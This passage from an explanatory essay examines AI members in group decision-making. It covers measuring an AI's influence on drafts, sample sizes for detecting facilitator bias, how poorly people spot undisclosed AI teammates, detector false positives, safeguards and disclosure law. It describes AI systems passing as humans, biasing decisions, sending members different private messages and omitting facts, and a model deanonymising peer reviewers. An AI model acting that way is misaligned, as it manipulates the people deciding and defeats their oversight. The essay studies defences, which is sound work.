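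Zaghouani proposes a more thorough method. Software splits the final text into clauses and scores how similar each clause is to each member's contribution. It then removes a contribution, generates the text again and checks whether the clause disappears. A member could ask what their comment influenced or why a clause is there, and the answer would include a level of confidence.

Removing a contribution gives better evidence of its influence than measuring similarity does, because two people can use the same phrase independently. But if Ana and Ben both asked for a free basic allowance, the clause would survive the removal of either comment, and the software might report that neither had mattered. It would have to remove both together to detect their influence. Tracing also starts from existing text, so it cannot reveal an option that the AI never put forward. Nobody has yet tested Zaghouani's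 proposed method on a real group.

### Why watching one committee is not enough

For their second charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues worked out how many groups they needed with a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which each group makes decisions both with and without the AI:

G = ((z for significance + z for power) / d)²

Here d is the average difference between a group's two results, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The z for significance depends on how strict the test is. Because the researchers were comparing two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator, they halved the usual 5 per cent threshold to 0.025, which gives a z of 2.24. The z for power depends on how sure they wanted to be of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance. They wanted to detect an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, so

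G = ((2.24 + 0.84) / 0.19)² ≈ 264 groups.

In the end, 225 groups finished, which lowers the chance of detecting an effect of that size to about 73 per cent.

Most groups choose a given rule only once, so researchers would have to compare different groups, which requires more groups. The table uses the same threshold and power throughout. Its last column gives the effect in standard deviations of the groups' results.

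| Size of the effect (standard deviations) | Groups needed if each decides with and without the AI | Groups needed in each condition if each decides once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 39 | 77 |
| 0.35 | 78 | 156 |
| 0.19 | 264 | 527 |
| 0.10 | 951 | 1,902 |

A committee that makes one decision a month and flips a coin each time to decide whether to use its AI would need about 1,054 meetings, or 88 years, to detect an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. After one year, it could expect to detect only a bias of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which its members would probably have noticed anyway. In practice, detection would be even harder, because the same people attend every meeting and remember the earlier ones. Yes-or-no decisions provide even less information. If an AI raised the chance of adopting a rule from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need nearly 1,600 groups in each condition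 to detect it, even at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Detecting a small bias can take hundreds of groups, so an organisation that watches a single committee can't detect it from that committee's decisions, however carefully it keeps records. Somebody has to test the AI beforehand, and the company that sells it can recruit enough groups to do so. A federation of residents' associations could also introduce the AI in a random half of its member associations first and compare the rules the two halves adopt.

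### Members who do not admit to being AI

These tests assume that someone knows which member is the AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when group members don't know. The data apparently come from the same team's experiment on supportive and contrarian AI teammates. After a text chat in groups of three, 786 people judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure.

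They labelled AI teammates as AI 31.7 per cent of the time and human teammates as AI 27.6 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the 462 judgements that a teammate was AI, 245 (53 per cent) were wrong, although AI agents made up nearly half of the teammates. At the same rates, if only one member in 20 were an AI, about 94 per cent of such judgements would be wrong.

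The AI agents wrote differently from people, using fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone. A statistical model trained on features like these picked out the AI in 95.3 per cent of groups with two people and one AI, compared with a third by guessing. To spot the AI, people relied more on how fast and fluently a teammate wrote, which was a poor guide. Detection would be harder in a real group, because every group in that test contained exactly one AI and the model's training data came from the same kind of agent.

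People who often use AI may be better at recognising its writing in longer texts. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), most people can tell whether AI wrote a self-presentation only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and training raises accuracy to only about 55 per cent, but people who use language models daily for writing do far better. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes five such people whose majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 non-fiction articles. That skill may not carry over to quick chats. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on an AI literacy test were no better at identifying AI teammates, although knowing about AI isn't the same as writing with it every day.

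Software for detecting AI-written text has improved quickly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current general-purpose models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram, a specialised detector, identified the same share and wrongly flagged none. The documents were essays, news, fiction and similar writing with an average length of 751 words, so the results don't show that software could judge a two-line message about pump hours.

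Detection is also harder when a person and an AI share the work. A resident could ask an AI for the best argument against meters and then put it in their own words. On a smaller set of documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in human prose 98 per cent of the time, while five other leading closed models did so 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

A group that uses these models to look for AI may also expose its members' identities. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It succeeded mostly with people who had published a lot online, so few of the residents would be at risk. Still, an agency that promised anonymity to people commenting on a rule could break that promise by asking a model who wrote the comments instead of whether AI wrote them.

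### The cost of a false accusation

Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a draft rule are AI-written, and a detector catches 97 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.01 per cent, it will wrongly flag about one human comment. If the rate is 1 per cent, it will wrongly flag 99, slightly more than the number of AI comments it catches.

False-positive rates vary enormously between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect, and found rates from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The rate also depends on how people read the results. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely labelled essays written before ChatGPT as "AI". For one of them, counting "mixed" labels as AI and accepting low-confidence results raised the false-positive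 rate about tenfold.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce how often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If two such detectors each wrongly flagged one text in 100, both would wrongly flag the same text only about once in 10,000.

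But this protection may fail non-native English speakers, who need it most. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. Schnell warns that these results may not apply to current detectors, but they still suggest a risk that a style wrongly flagged by one detector may also be flagged by others.

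An unproven accusation can do lasting damage. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes online art communities that put artists suspected of using AI on trial, with live streams, money at stake and a vote. The artists who lost faced blacklisting, public warnings and cancelled work. People often took withdrawal as a confession, though an artist might have other reasons not to draw in front of a hostile audience. Similarly, a village that accuses a resident while trying to protect itself from an AI might drive that resident away from its meetings.

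*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that people who admit to using AI face stigma, and that when people believe AI use is common, they may suspect anyone who reports none of hiding it. A group can avoid some of this by asking a suspected member to explain the argument aloud instead of asking whether AI wrote it. A member who can defend the argument against questions has made it their own, whoever wrote it.

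### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Disclosure is easy, and a group can't limit an AI it doesn't know about. But a label doesn't reliably reduce an AI's influence. Chen and colleagues' players were warned that some partners might be AI, yet in groups with many AI members they still moved towards the AI members' descriptions. Labels can also harm people who rely on an AI to speak for them. In the South Korean experiment summarised in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the AI posted the junior member's views alongside its own counterarguments, and nobody could tell which were which. Marking the messages that came from a person might have made the seniors take them more seriously, but it would also have revealed who sent them, because each group had only one junior.

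Chen and colleagues' experiment is the main evidence for limiting the share of AI members. It supports keeping the share low, but it tested only one group at each share, so any specific cap, such as 20 per cent, would be a guess. The share of members may also be the wrong thing to limit, since a single AI member can write most of the words in a discussion. Limiting message length and randomising the speaking order could reduce the advantages that Anthis and colleagues' delegates gained from writing more or speaking last, but nobody has tested these measures.

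An AI without a vote cannot cast the deciding one. But even without votes, the three copies on the committee of nine could still persuade, summarise and set the order of the votes, and the charity facilitators had no vote either. The AI in the South Korean groups had no vote and no clear effect on decisions, but the experiment was too small to show that advisory AIs are harmless.

Using different models in different seats should reduce the risk that every AI member makes the same mistake, but buying them from different companies may not be enough. When Desai and colleagues asked a leading model to name the maker of a text, it usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and text by Alibaba's models for GPT's. One possible reason is distillation, which means training one company's model on the output of another's. Similar style doesn't prove similar opinions, so a better test is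 to give each model the same 50 past decisions and count how often they make the same errors.

Published instructions and complete logs let people check an AI's behaviour. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* follows a readable rulebook and cites the rules it applied for each decision. An auditor could see that it keeps invoking a rule about seeking the middle ground. But the cited rule may not have caused the decision, so the auditor should also change the rule and check whether the behaviour changes. An AI adviser's log would have to include the material the adviser found but didn't use. In the meters example, such a log would have revealed the six missing facts.

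Sending every message to the whole group is a simpler form of openness. Córdova and colleagues tested one facilitator that wrote privately to each member and another that wrote to everyone. Participants rated the private version lower on nearly every question than others rated the open one, and some disliked that it told people different things. Both versions helped the same number of groups find the best candidate, so openness did not appear to make the facilitator less effective. Private messages may still be useful for encouraging a shy member, if the group can read them afterwards.

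There is little direct evidence that human control of drafting removes an AI's influence. An editor who corrects an AI's draft still starts from the AI's options and categories. Having members write down their own proposals before anyone sees an AI draft should help more, but this too needs testing. Zaghouani would give people a veto over the final text and let each participant challenge three clauses per round, with extra challenges for members of under-represented groups. The formula for extra challenges would give people whose view makes up 20 per cent of the discussion a total of 4.6, presumably rounded. Challenges would help with clauses that misstate what someone said, but less with proposals the AI left out of the draft.

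Identity checks work best before a decision. The Los Angeles air regulator contacted supposed senders only after their messages had arrived, and too few replied for it to draw a conclusion. If the agency had counted only messages that the named senders confirmed, forging names would have been much less useful. But confirmation only shows that a person agreed to send the message. A company could still ask half a million people to approve text that an AI wrote, and 20,000 confirmed messages would then not be 20,000 independent opinions. Strict checks can also exclude people who lack suitable documents or fear reprisals.

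### What the rules require

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers very little group deliberation. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated. The law forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. According to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), the vote must be in an election. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a residents' vote on a water rule, a regulator's vote on gas heaters, or a hidden AI that didn't mislead anyone on purpose.

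AB 410 was a bill to change this law. It passed the state's lower house, but in August 2025 a committee in the upper house held it back. The session ended a year later, and Wiley Rein's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) does not list it among the bills that passed. Legislators passed AB 1609, which would require large businesses to tell people when they are talking to a customer-service chatbot. That bill doesn't deal with group decisions, and it still needed the governor's approval as of early September 2026.

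The European Union's AI Act goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an AI agent must disclose whom it is acting for. An AI delegate at the residents' meeting would have to say that it is an AI and name the household that sent it. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general statement that a website uses AI. The guidelines suggest that digital identity wallets could store proof of who an agent is and what it may do. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

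The duty doesn't apply when a person passes on what an AI wrote, such as when Dev reads out an argument from the chatbot on his phone. The same is probably true of many AI-written comments that people send to regulators under their own names. Organisations must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they need not do so if a person has properly reviewed the text, which means more than checking the spelling. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and had until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

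Before the guidelines appeared, GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* pointed out that it was unclear whether agents' actions, such as likes and shares, needed labels. An agent that talks to members must identify itself, but it is less clear that one that only votes in an online poll must, since a vote is also an action. Even full compliance would not solve the four-facts problem, because Article 50 requires a company to reveal that its system is an AI, but not how the system chose what to tell people.

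Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors make many decisions by discussion, restricts AI-written comments. Its information page on large language models tells editors not to use a model to generate their comments, which should represent a person's own thoughts. Other editors may strike out or hide comments that are obviously AI-generated, and someone who keeps posting them may lose the right to edit. The page is guidance on the site's practices, not a formal policy. The WikiProject AI Cleanup guide also calls such comments inappropriate, especially if the editor doesn't disclose that AI wrote them.

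Editors may still use AI to improve the wording of their own ideas, for example to check their grammar in a second language. This distinction suits a discussion better than a ban on all AI-written prose, because it protects people who need help with wording. But it is hard to enforce. Editors may hide only comments that are obviously AI-generated, so the rule mostly affects people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Someone who asks a model for a less polished comment, or rewrites its argument by hand, will usually escape notice.
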